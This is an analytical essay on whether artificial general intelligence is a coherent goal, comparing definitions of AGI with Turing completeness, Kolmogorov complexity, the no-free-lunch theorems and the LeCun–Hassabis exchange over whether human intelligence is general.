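# Whether AGI Is a Meaningful Target: Turing Completeness and Universal Search as Accounts of Generality

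## What is meant by AGI, and the ideas from computing it is compared with

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that is competent across a wide range of tasks, usually judged against human ability. Companies and researchers name it as their goal but disagree about what kind of thing it is. AGI could be a single capability that a system either has or lacks, a matter of degree with no point that marks its arrival, or a loose collection of skills with nothing definite in common. People who take the first view often compare AGI with the general-purpose computer, which can run any program once its design passes a fairly low threshold.

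### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper on the military consequences of new technologies by Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland. Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can do the work of a human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. Such a system had to be able to replace a human brain in tasks ranging from organising a mine to planning a battle, but it did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious.

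The term spread by a different route. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI and could not settle on a title. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel accepted it without great enthusiasm and learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The existing alternative, "strong AI", implied that a chess champion like IBM's Deep Blue was "weak", and the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds.

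The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that the term "AGI" caught on among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as games (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*). "General" therefore began largely as the opposite of "narrow", which leaves open how wide a range of tasks a system must handle. Goertzel wrote that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, though some systems can be more general than others.

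He did like its echo of the "g factor" in psychology. People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this pattern to a common factor, g. This gives "general intelligence" at least a definite, measurable sense, although some cognitive scientists dispute that g is more than a product of the tests and the culture that sets them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to this literature.

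### Three current meanings

The most familiar meaning of AGI is AI that matches a human across tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult, both in the breadth of its mental abilities and in how good it is at each. The paper takes ten broad abilities from a standard psychological model of human cognition, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gives each a tenth of the total score. A system that scores 100% is an AGI. In the paper's 2025 tests, GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. With results this uneven, the total depends heavily on the weights. If memory storage counted for half the total, GPT-5 would score far lower.

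*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to using humans as the yardstick for AGI. Human abilities vary with upbringing, schooling and access to tools, and the paper argues that "human-level" refers to no canonical set of tasks, no agreed way of adding up abilities and no fixed budget of resources. Hendrycks and colleagues meet part of this objection by specifying a kind of human and a list of tests, but the list and the weights are still their own choice.

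A second meaning is economic. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of AI, had already argued in 2005 that real human-level AI would mean that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. He wanted to get there with educable systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, point out that OpenAI's wording, unlike many other definitions, does not explicitly require generality. A large enough collection of specialised programs might satisfy the wording if it is read literally. They also cite press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on yet another definition, a financial test of at least $100 billion in profits.

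The third meaning concerns learning. François Chollet, who designed a benchmark of abstract puzzles called ARC, proposed in 2019 that a system's intelligence is how efficiently it acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and amount of experience. ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the benchmark, defines AGI in *ARC-AGI Series* as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans. It rejects the economic definition as a measure of intelligence because a developer with unlimited training data can train a system to perform well at any given task. If two programs play a new card game equally well, one after ten million practice games and the other after ten, they will score the same on a test of performance. On Chollet's account, the second is much more intelligent, provided it started with no more relevant knowledge.

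AGI has other definitions too. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort definitions by whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by whether the tasks include anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. This gives eight definitions, and a system could meet one without meeting another. A claim that AGI has arrived is therefore unclear unless it specifies a definition. Executives of Nvidia and OpenAI made such claims in September 2026, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that they specified no definition.

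The breadth of a system's abilities is also separate from their quality. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes the pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as general but barely articulate. Many people now use "AGI" to mean something both general and superhuman, which conflates breadth with quality.

### Turing machines and the universal machine

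The ideas from computing have exact definitions. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described simple abstract devices he called automatic machines, now known as Turing machines. *Turing Machines* (De Mol, 2018) explains that they serve to investigate the extent and limits of computation. A Turing machine has a tape of unlimited length, divided into cells that each hold one symbol or a blank, and a head that stands over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step, a finite table of rules determines, from the current state and the symbol under the head, which symbol to write, whether to move one cell left or right, and which state to enter next.

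Here is the complete table of a machine that swaps 0s and 1s:

| State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | right | A |
| A | 1 | 0 | right | A |
| A | blank | blank | stays | stop |

Started on the first digit of 011, it writes 1, then 0, then 0, reaches the blank and stops. The tape now holds 100.

A machine for adding numbers needs a different table of rules from a machine for sorting a list. Turing proved that a single machine, with one table that never changes, can do the work of all such machines. It can do this because a table of rules is a finite piece of text, which someone can write on a tape like any other data.

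This universal machine can swap digits if its tape holds the three rules above, written in code, followed by the input 011. Two marks on the tape record that the swapping machine is in state A and that its head is on the first digit. In each round, the universal machine reads the marked state and digit, moves along the tape to the coded rule that begins with them, and returns to the data to apply it. In the first round it reads A and 0, so it replaces the 0 with a 1, shifts the position mark one cell to the right and records the new state, which is again A. After three rounds the input has become 100. In the fourth round the machine finds the rule for a blank and stops.

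The universal machine's own table contains only rules for looking up and applying other rules, with none specific to swapping digits, so it would add if the adding machine's table were on the tape. It runs more slowly than the machine it simulates because it takes many steps to carry out each of that machine's steps. De Mol (2025), in *Notes to Turing Machines*, traces the theoretical basis of the stored-program computer back to this treatment of programs as data. A phone works on the same principle when its owner opens a different app to turn it into a calculator, a camera or a chess opponent.

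A system is Turing complete if it can simulate a universal Turing machine, given unlimited time and memory. To do this, it needs memory that can grow without limit, steps that depend on what the memory holds, and the ability to repeat steps with no bound fixed in advance. Nearly all ordinary programming languages are Turing complete, and so is Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. A four-function calculator is not, and neither is a programming language in which the number of rounds of every loop must be set before the loop begins. No physical computer is Turing complete in the strict sense, because its memory is finite. People who call a laptop Turing complete mean that it would be if its memory could grow without limit.

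In the common formulation of the Church–Turing thesis, given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation. If the thesis is correct, no design limited to effective procedures, however clever, can compute more than a Turing machine can. *Turing machines* (Tamburrini, 1998) describes these procedures as mechanical, stepwise and deterministic, and adds that the logician Alonzo Church independently advanced an equivalent claim. The thesis has no proof in the ordinary sense because it equates an informal notion with a formal one, but every serious attempt to define mechanical computation has picked out the same class of functions.

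Two points about the Church-Turing thesis matter for the debate over AGI. If the thesis is right, the limits of Turing machines apply to every mechanical method. For example, no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop. The thesis also sets no limit on time, so a computation that needs a trillion years still counts as possible.

### Measuring the length of a program

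A universal machine can run any program, but programs vary greatly in length, and several formal accounts of generality depend on that difference. The description length of a program is the number of bits needed to write it for a chosen reference machine, which is a particular universal Turing machine or programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

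A program that amounts to "print 7 a million times" produces a string of a million 7s, and in most languages it takes a few hundred bits at most. For a million digits from repeated rolls of a fair ten-sided die, almost certainly no program does much better than to contain the digits themselves, which takes about 3.32 million bits. This is because there are far fewer short programs than strings. There are about 2^3,321,928 strings of a million digits, but fewer than 2^3,321,900 programs shorter than 3,321,900 bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in a hundred million has a program that short.

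A string can look random and still have low Kolmogorov complexity. The first million digits of π pass ordinary tests for randomness, yet a short program computes them. No general method can find the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Suppose a short program could do this. With a few extra lines, it could go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. The whole program would be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would have printed a string that no program of that length can print. This is a contradiction, so no such program exists.

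The choice of reference machine affects every one of these lengths. A language designer could build in a one-letter command that prints one particular million-digit string, and in that language the string would be very simple. The damage has a limit, however. Anyone with a program for machine V can run it on machine U by putting an interpreter for V in front of it. If K_U(x) and K_V(x) are the complexities of an object x on the two machines, then

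K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

where c is roughly the length of the interpreter and is the same for every x. An interpreter of ten thousand bits hardly matters for an object with a complexity of three million. For an object with a complexity of two hundred bits, the choice of machine can decide almost everything.

### Universality and generality

People tend to use the word "general" for two different properties. Universality is the ability to carry out any computation given unlimited time and memory. Generality is success on a wide range of tasks within limited time, memory and data.

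A machine can be universal, or Turing-complete, without being competent in practice. For example, a short program can play perfect chess by following every possible line of play to its end and working backwards, and any Turing-complete machine can run it in principle. But by a classic estimate there are some 10^120 possible games, so no computer running it will ever finish. Competence doesn't require universality either. A fixed circuit that always stops after the same number of steps is not universal, yet a large enough one might translate, diagnose patients and give legal advice competently in every case that comes up in a working day.

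Universality is also all-or-nothing, while generality comes in degrees. Measuring generality requires specifying which tasks count and how much weight each has, whereas the definition of universality mentions no particular tasks.

Many people in this debate use "generality" and "universality" differently. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight notions of generality in machine learning alone, including the variety of tasks a system performs, its capacity to be trained for any task, and its success on data absent from its training. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter used "universal intelligence" for a formal score of how well an agent does across all computable environments. It measures performance, so it goes well beyond Turing completeness. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calls the human brain general because he thinks it could learn anything computable with enough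 time, memory and data. That is much closer to universality than to generality as defined above. Hassabis and Elon Musk accused their critics of confusing general with universal intelligence, and Goldfeder and colleagues replied that humans have neither.

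## The argument that no intelligence is general

Many definitions of AGI compare a machine with a person, and so assume that human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to step down as Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected that assumption in *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, published on 15 December 2025. Demis Hassabis answered him on X, and LeCun replied.

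### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun objected that people say "general intelligence" when they mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised. In *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*, Sullivan quotes his explanation of why it does not feel specialised. "We're general in all of the problems that we can imagine," LeCun said, but there are many problems that people cannot imagine and therefore cannot apprehend.

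The explanation is that people judge their own generality from biased evidence. Someone who judged their hearing only by the sounds they had heard would think it perfect, because they would never count the bat calls they had missed. Similarly, success on familiar problems is weak evidence of ability on problems that have never occurred to anyone. LeCun's examples fit this explanation less well. He said that humans are bad at chess because they lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves, and that other animals beat people at some tasks. But people can imagine perfect chess and know they do not play it, so they do notice some of their limits.

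The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports most of Hassabis's reply, in which he accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the tasks it learns from. By generality he meant the ability, in theory, to learn anything computable, and in that sense he called human brains and AI foundation models "approximate Turing Machines". He found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

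Only the remark about inventions is evidence of generality as defined earlier, because it shows that people can succeed, within real limits, at tasks very different from those that shaped their brains.

According to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*, LeCun replied that the disagreement is largely about words. He accepted that the brain is Turing complete in theory, but said it is highly inefficient for most computational problems and can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions.

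Hassabis and LeCun therefore agreed that brains are universal in theory and that finite systems specialise in practice. They differed in that Hassabis compared human achievements with the life of early hunter-gatherers, while LeCun compared human abilities with all mathematical functions.

### Earlier versions of the claim

LeCun had argued this way for years. Columbia Engineering reported that in a talk at Columbia University he said he hated the term AGI and preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence". In AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, a clip from a 2019 interview with Lex Fridman, he described a thought experiment about sight. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain, where the visual areas mostly connect neighbouring points. Suppose someone cut an infant's optic nerve and inserted a device that shuffled the fibres in a fixed way. The brain would still receive every pixel,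 but points close together in the world would arrive far apart. LeCun was certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

LeCun also compared the problems people miss to heat. A physicist describes a gas by a few numbers, such as its pressure and temperature, and leaves out the position and speed of each molecule. He said those motions could have strong structure that people are not wired to perceive.

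Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, called humans "very far from being general intelligences" in a 2014 blog post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. He wrote that people would be pretty hopeless at predicting the behaviour of a complicated Turing machine picked at random. A commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power can predict random Turing machines. If so, this failure does not set humans apart from any other system.

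Armstrong also worried that a general mind, though possible, might be less powerful than a specialised one that was equally hard to build. The earlier reply does not address this. He imagined scoring minds from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific intelligence, then multiplying the three scores to get each mind's power. If minds scoring (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) were equally hard to build, their power would be 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most specialised would be the one to build. The numbers are invented, and Armstrong remained convinced that general intelligence is possible. The commenter's counterexample was that people learned to specialise in chemical engineering and programming before evolution produced any creature specialised for them.

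Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, used a much stricter definition, under which an agent is general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. Humans fail this test, he argued, because narrow AI programs already do things no person could learn, such as working out passwords from the sound of typing or predicting someone's age from an image of the retina. He accepted that, by this definition, AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. His argument depends almost entirely on the definition. If a dolphin could learn a single thing that a machine could not, the machine would not be an AGI, however much else it could do. Few people who ask whether a company is close to AGI have that standard in mind.

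### Counting the functions

LeCun's remark about the fraction of functions rests on a short calculation. A yes/no function of n bits gives an answer for every possible string of n bits. There are 2^n such strings and two possible answers for each, so the number of functions is

2^(2^n).

Two bits give four possible inputs (00, 01, 10 and 11), so there are sixteen functions that map each input to yes or no. One returns yes only when both bits are 1, and another returns yes only when the bits differ.

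Suppose that b bits describe a machine completely, including everything it has learned. There are 2^b descriptions of that length, and each specifies at most one function, so all machines of that size together compute at most 2^b functions.

Take n = 20 and b = 1,000. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 inputs, and so 2^1,048,576 functions. The machines cover at most 2^1,000 of them, which is a share of

2^1,000 / 2^1,048,576 = 2^−1,047,576.

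That is one in a number with 315,352 digits. For the optic nerve, n is about a million, so there are 2^1,000,000 possible inputs and 2^(2^1,000,000) functions. (LeCun mistakenly gave Fridman the first figure as the number of functions.) Even if it took a billion billion bits to describe a brain, b would be only about 2^60, which is far smaller than 2^1,000,000.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to every finite computer. A laptop with a one-terabyte drive stores about 8 × 10^12 bits, so the drive's possible contents can specify at most about 2^(8 × 10^12) functions. There are 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, black-and-white icons eight pixels wide and eight pixels high, so there are 2^(1.8 × 10^19) functions that give a yes or no answer for each icon. The share of these that the drive can specify is practically zero, even though the pictures are tiny, yet nobody calls a laptop special-purpose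 for that reason. People call it general-purpose because its owner can give it a new program for a new task, and the programs people want are short enough to fit.

Nearly all the functions that the laptop misses are tables of arbitrary answers. Almost every function of 64 bits has a Kolmogorov complexity close to the maximum of about 2^64 bits, so specifying one takes about as much space as writing out all its answers. No person or machine could learn such a function from examples, because the answers already seen don't help predict the others. A pocket calculator, a brain and a data centre can each compute almost none of the functions of 64 bits, so the fraction a system can compute doesn't show whether it is narrow or broad.

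The shuffled optic nerve is better evidence that humans are specialised. The shuffled image contains the same information as the normal one, and a neural network that connects every pixel to every unit in its first layer learns equally well from either, as long as the shuffle never changes. If LeCun is right about the infant, a brain does not learn equally well from both. In return, being wired to treat neighbouring points as belonging together presumably helps a child learn quickly in a world where they usually do.

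### The no-free-lunch theorem

Hassabis's concession about specialisation referred to a theorem about search. The theorem covers methods that search a finite set of points, each with an unknown value. A method queries one point at a time, may use the values it has seen to choose the next, and never queries the same point twice. Its score depends only on the values it finds and the order in which it finds them. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that a method that performs better on one class of problems always performs worse on another. If every possible assignment of values to points has equal weight, all search methods have the same average score. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, give the example of a method that climbs towards higher values, which on average finds the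 maximum no sooner than one that heads downhill.

A small example shows how this works. A function assigns 0 or 1 to each of three points, a, b and c, so there are eight possible functions. The goal is to find a point with the value 1. The table shows which query first finds one under two opposite search orders.

| Values at a, b, c | Order a, b, c | Order c, b, a |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | never | never |
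| 001 | third | first |
| 010 | second | second |
| 011 | second | first |
| 100 | first | third |
| 101 | first | first |
| 110 | first | second |
| 111 | first | first |

Each of the two orders succeeds on the first query in four cases, on the second in two and on the third in one, and fails in the remaining case. The other four orders give the same totals.

A method that chooses each query based on earlier results does no better. Suppose it queries a and gets a 0. The remaining functions are 000, 001, 010 and 011. Two of them have a 1 at b and two have a 1 at c, so neither is a better choice for the next query. However many points there are, and whatever results the method has so far, exactly half of the remaining functions have a 1 at any given unqueried point.

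*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) summarises the theorem's version for learning, in which every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible yes/no labellings. Yampolskiy thought that an AI could avoid the theorem by containing many algorithms and choosing among them, but those algorithms and the rule for choosing among them together form a single algorithm, which has the same average as any other.

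The assumption of equal weights is much easier to dispute. Let a, b and c be three ladders, from shortest to longest, and write 1 for a ladder that reaches the roof and 0 for one that doesn't. If a ladder reaches, every longer one does too, so only 000, 001, 011 and 111 can occur. Trying the longest ladder first succeeds at once in three of these four cases, while trying the shortest first does so in only one.

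Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all methods tie on a set of equally likely functions if, and only if, the set contains every rearrangement of each function in it. The ladder set contains 001 but not 100, which has the same values in a different order, so the methods do not all tie on it. Few sets meet this condition. The eight functions on three points form 256 possible sets, counting the empty one, and only 16 of them qualify. With ten points, 2^11 of the 2^1,024 possible sets qualify. Igel and Toussaint add that the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to qualify.

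### Giving simple problems more weight

Rejecting equal weights still leaves the question of which weights to use instead. Everitt and colleagues studied a task distribution that favours functions with short programs. Each function f gets a weight proportional to

2^(−K(f)),

where K(f) is its Kolmogorov complexity, so every extra bit halves the weight. Their reason is that some computer program may well have produced the function. If coin flips chose the bits of that program, each function would turn up with roughly this probability.

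With these weights, and enough points, they proved that some search methods do better on average than others. The proof compares two functions that are each 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. In the first function, the 1 is at the first point, which a short program can specify however many points there are. In the second, it is at a point with no short description, which takes about 20 bits to specify among a million points. The two functions are rearrangements of each other but have very different weights, so the condition for a tie fails.

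The advantage is small, however. Everitt and colleagues also proved that the average number of queries needed to find the maximum grows in proportion to the number of points, whatever the method. This is because of functions that are 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else, which they call needle-in-a-haystack functions. With a million points, each of these functions takes only about 20 bits to describe, so each has a weight of very roughly one in a million. But there are a million of them, so their combined share of the total weight never falls below some fixed level, however many points there are. Finding the needle among a million points takes about 500,000 queries on average, because each 0 rules out only the point queried. The fixed level may be extremely low, as Everitt and colleagues stress, so one method can still be far better than another in practice. Even so, their result shows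 that a problem can be simple to describe but hard to solve by search.

Learning from data is a more favourable case. Goldblum and colleagues start from the link between prediction and compression. Anyone who has a good classifier and the inputs needs few extra bits to recover the labels. Random labels do not compress, so no classifier of modest size can fit a large number of them. For n data points with random labels from C classes, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier p satisfies

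CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log(1/δ) + c).

CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty for giving low probability to the correct labels, and c is a constant. Pure guessing scores ln C. With a million random yes/no labels and a classifier of 10,000 bits, the last bracket is a little over 10,000 if c is small. The classifier can then beat guessing by only about 1%.

Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real image collections, and of most of the tables they tried, to well below the size that random labels would need. They also turned each row of tables on subjects such as airline delays into a small image and gave the images to convolutional networks, which are designed for pictures and connect neighbouring pixels. The networks predicted well even though the tables had no spatial structure. LeCun had compared the brain's visual wiring to a convolutional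 network, so this result weakens the impression that such wiring is useless when neighbouring points are unrelated. It does not refute him, because a table is a far smaller problem than a million shuffled pixels, and he claimed only that the infant would never see as well as others do.

Language models also favoured simplicity. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that need longer formulas, and its larger versions preferred simple sequences more strongly. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights tended to produce repetitive sequences. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible design with a preference for simplicity can handle many kinds of data, and that the no-free-lunch theorems are not directly relevant to how people build real models. They also calculate that a developer who used 20,000 test examples to choose among 100 million models would,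 with more than 99% probability, estimate the chosen model's accuracy to within 3.4 percentage points. So a system that picks from many algorithms, as Yampolskiy imagined, can work well on real problems, but only because those problems have structure.

LeCun's point about biased evidence also applies to these datasets. People collected them because they found the questions worth asking, so their simplicity may partly reflect human interests. In a 2019 passage that Yampolskiy quotes, François Chollet argued that our universe's physical laws make it a specialised environment, so the tasks it presents are not uniformly distributed. He then asked whether human intelligence would work on every task in that universe. If it would, AI research is a problem with a solution, and copying the brain might be the quickest way to reach it. If human intelligence is instead a broad but ad hoc ability that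 suits human concerns, the field has no natural end point. The results on compression and search do not show which is true.

### AGI relative to tasks and resources

Angshul Majumdar made the dependence on a task distribution part of the definition of AGI in *The Relativity of AGI*, which appeared in January 2026. He writes

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B),

which means that agent A counts as an AGI relative to a family of tasks T, a task distribution μ, a performance measure Π and a budget B of resources such as time, memory and data. Without these four, he argues, the statement "A is an AGI" is undefined.

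Nine axioms set out what the agent must do. The first, breadth, requires that

P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

for a task τ drawn from μ. With θ = 0.8 and δ = 0.05, the agent must score at least 0.8 on tasks that make up at least 95% of the weight. The next four require it to learn new tasks with limited practice, to benefit from experience on other tasks, to combine skills, and to cope with small changes to a task. The last four concern pursuing goals independently, using tools, judging its own chances of success and keeping to constraints. The axiom about benefiting from other tasks bears directly on whether AGI is one capability or a collection. A bundle of separate programs, none of which learns anything from the others' tasks, would fail it however many tasks it covered.

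Majumdar also rejects the definition of AGI as a system that can solve any problem. If "any problem" includes deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, no algorithm can do it. If the definition excludes such problems, he argues, its meaning depends entirely on what it excludes, and "universal problem solver" is an uninformative name for competence in a limited area. The first point is a theorem, but the second is a debatable interpretation. The jobs that an adult could learn in a year are a limited class, but a machine that could do all of them would be remarkable, and calling it general would be informative.

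Some of Majumdar's formal results are sound but modest. He proves that an agent can count as an AGI under one task distribution and not under another, by putting all the weight first on a task the agent does well and then on one it does badly. He also proves that if the distribution can be anything, an agent's guaranteed average is its score on its worst task. Both results hold for any weighted average, such as a student's final grade.

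Other results are stated more strongly than their proofs support. Majumdar states that arbitrarily small changes to the task distribution can destroy an agent's status as an AGI, but his proof uses a change larger than the allowed failure rate. Suppose the axiom allows failure on 5% of tasks by weight and the agent fails on 2%. Moving 1% of the weight onto tasks it fails raises its failure rate to about 3%, which is still allowed. Only a shift of just over 3% would disqualify it. An arbitrarily small change is enough only if the agent is already at the limit. The proof of a similar theorem, on robustness to changes in the tasks themselves, works only when the allowed failure rate is zero.

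Majumdar's result on transfer is a standard inequality from learning theory. If an agent adapts to n practice tasks, the expected gap between its average score on them and its average over the whole distribution is at most √(2I/n), where I measures how much information the adapted agent carries about those tasks. This limits the error in measuring an agent's performance, but not how far skills can transfer. A small I means a small gap, so the inequality implies that measured gains are reliable when I is small, whereas Majumdar concludes that they are unreliable.

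The most ambitious theorem is that no program can correctly decide, for every agent, whether it is an AGI. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. But Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run forever, and Majumdar's agents have fixed budgets. It is easy to decide whether a program prints 1 within a thousand steps by running it for a thousand steps. The infinite range of possible tasks might still make the question undecidable, but the proof does not show that it does.

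Majumdar interprets these results to mean that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are "category errors", and that plans for AI systems to improve themselves are ill-posed if they require a system to certify its own generality. But a forecast is a definite claim if it names its test, such as a full score on the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues measure. A system could also improve itself by relying on good evidence that its successor is better, as human engineers do, without a procedure that correctly classifies every possible agent.

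How much the choice of task distribution matters also depends on the agent. An agent that passed the threshold on every task in T would satisfy the breadth axiom under every distribution over T, so nobody would need to agree on the weights. GPT-5's scores were uneven, and it was far from passing on every task.

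## The argument from Turing completeness

If generality always depends on a choice of tasks and weights, two people who choose differently can disagree about AGI indefinitely. Turing completeness is a kind of generality that avoids this problem, because a design either can simulate a universal Turing machine or can't, whatever tasks anyone chooses. In 2023, two essays on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk, tried to apply this idea to minds.

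### General intelligence as an all-or-nothing property

Some researchers expect AI systems to become abruptly more capable when they become general. Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, traced his own expectation to a single belief, that a system either is an AGI or isn't, "with nothing in-between". In outline, he argues for it like this:

1. Some important abilities are all-or-nothing. A Turing-complete system can simulate any other computing system, and a system that falls just short cannot.
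2. The bar for such an ability can be low. Very simple rules are enough to make a system Turing complete.
3. Human thought is Turing complete, because people can imagine and model any mathematical object.
4. Mathematics can describe everything in the world, so people can come to understand any system, given enough time and paper.
5. Any agent lives in a world much larger than its own mind and can't know in advance what kinds of thing it will meet. It therefore needs the same ability to model anything.
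6. General intelligence is therefore one ability, which a system has or lacks, and every general intelligence has it in the sense that humans do.

People can keep only a few things in mind at once, so the claim that they can model anything relies on what Ruthenis calls chunking. Nobody can follow every trader in a city, but an economist can think about a market as a single object with its own rules. A chess player turns a long series of moves into a strategy. Ruthenis regards the remaining limits as merely quantitative, since people can write down what they can't hold in their heads.

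Taken literally, the claim is false, because almost all functions are tables of arbitrary answers, and chunking can't shorten something that has no pattern. The claim is much more plausible for objects with fairly short descriptions, but how short depends on the person's memory and time.

Ruthenis's second analogy is to probability theory. A short list of reasonable requirements determines the rules of probability, so anyone who reasons correctly under uncertainty has to follow them. He infers that there may likewise be only one way to be generally intelligent. But the rules of probability determine the right answer without determining how to reach it. If one gambler lists every possible hand and another deals ten thousand practice hands and counts, both will get roughly the same odds.

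Ruthenis does not expect the jump to be visible at once. Modern humans lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years before they built civilisations, and the core of general intelligence could likewise form inside an AI before it had much memory or much influence over the rest of the system. He accepts that an outside observer could hardly tell such a weak AGI from an advanced system without the core. His view is therefore hard to test, because it is compatible with a gradual rise in ability. The property is also an awkward research goal, because a developer could reach it without noticing.

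### An AI that accepts any goal

Liron Shapira (2023), in *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*, makes a prediction about design. He calls an AI "goal-complete" if it takes an arbitrary goal as its input and produces actions that effectively steer the future towards that goal. His argument runs:

1. A universal Turing machine can run any other machine's computation. In the same way, a goal-complete AI can pursue any other AI's goal.
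2. Engineers once designed a separate circuit for each electronic device. They later switched, almost everywhere, to a programmable chip with a program installed on it.
3. They could do so because all these devices were processing information, and a programmable chip can process information in any way.
4. The tools and narrow AI systems of today are all ways of steering the world towards outcomes that somebody wants.
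5. AI will therefore converge on goal-complete designs, which receive the particular goal as an input.

The arcade game Breakout came out in 1976 on a circuit board that could play nothing else. Shapira thinks anyone who understood Turing completeness could have looked at that board and known that single-purpose hardware was not the future. Today an electric toothbrush has the same basic architecture as the computer that guided the Apollo lunar lander. He answers people who dismiss AI because of language models' limitations in the same way, saying that the convergence on general-purpose systems has not finished. In 2023 he saw GPT-4 as the furthest step so far, because it accepted almost any request a person could put into words.

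The comparison with computers contains four separate claims, and some are much better supported than others.

| Claim | For computers | For minds |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp threshold | A design can simulate every machine or it can't | A mind is general or it isn't |
| Low threshold | Very simple designs qualify | A simple mechanism is enough |
| One design | Programmable chips replaced most special circuits | One kind of AI will replace many |
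| Nothing higher | No machine computes more than a universal one, if the Church–Turing thesis is right | No mind could understand what people never could |

### The sharp threshold

The threshold for computers is exact only because the definition allows unlimited memory. A machine with b bits of memory has at most 2^b different states. With three bits it has eight, so unless it receives new input, it must stop or start repeating itself within eight steps. The same reasoning applies to a laptop, which has vastly more states, and to a brain if a finite number of bits can describe it. One reader of Ruthenis's post could see a binary difference between minds only by focusing on a Turing machine's infinite memory and implicitly infinite speed, and saw a wide range of ability in actual minds.

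Pen and paper are a reasonable answer to this, because a Turing machine is itself a small finite device attached to an unlimited tape. The fair comparison is with a person who has an unlimited notebook. That person would be universal, but only because following a short table of rules is so easy. Following rules may even be harder for people than for machines. Another reader of *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argued that conscious thought, the flexible part of the mind, can follow only tens of steps reliably. Someone who gets 99% of steps right has about one chance in 23,000 of completing a thousand steps without a mistake. Checking the work would help a great deal, but how far a person can compute would then depend on care and patience, which come in degrees.

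The commenter cfoster0 raised the more basic objection that general-purpose computers became Turing-complete decades ago without becoming intelligent. Ruthenis replied that universality is only a prerequisite, and that a mind also needs an algorithm that can plan with any model the universal part constructs. On this account, general intelligence is that planner, and "its binariness is inherited from the binariness of Turing-completeness".

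The reply answers the objection about computers, but depending on something all-or-nothing doesn't mean that planning is all-or-nothing too. People play the piano with varying degrees of skill, even though playing requires strings, which a piano either has or lacks. Ruthenis needs a separate reason to think that planning is all-or-nothing.

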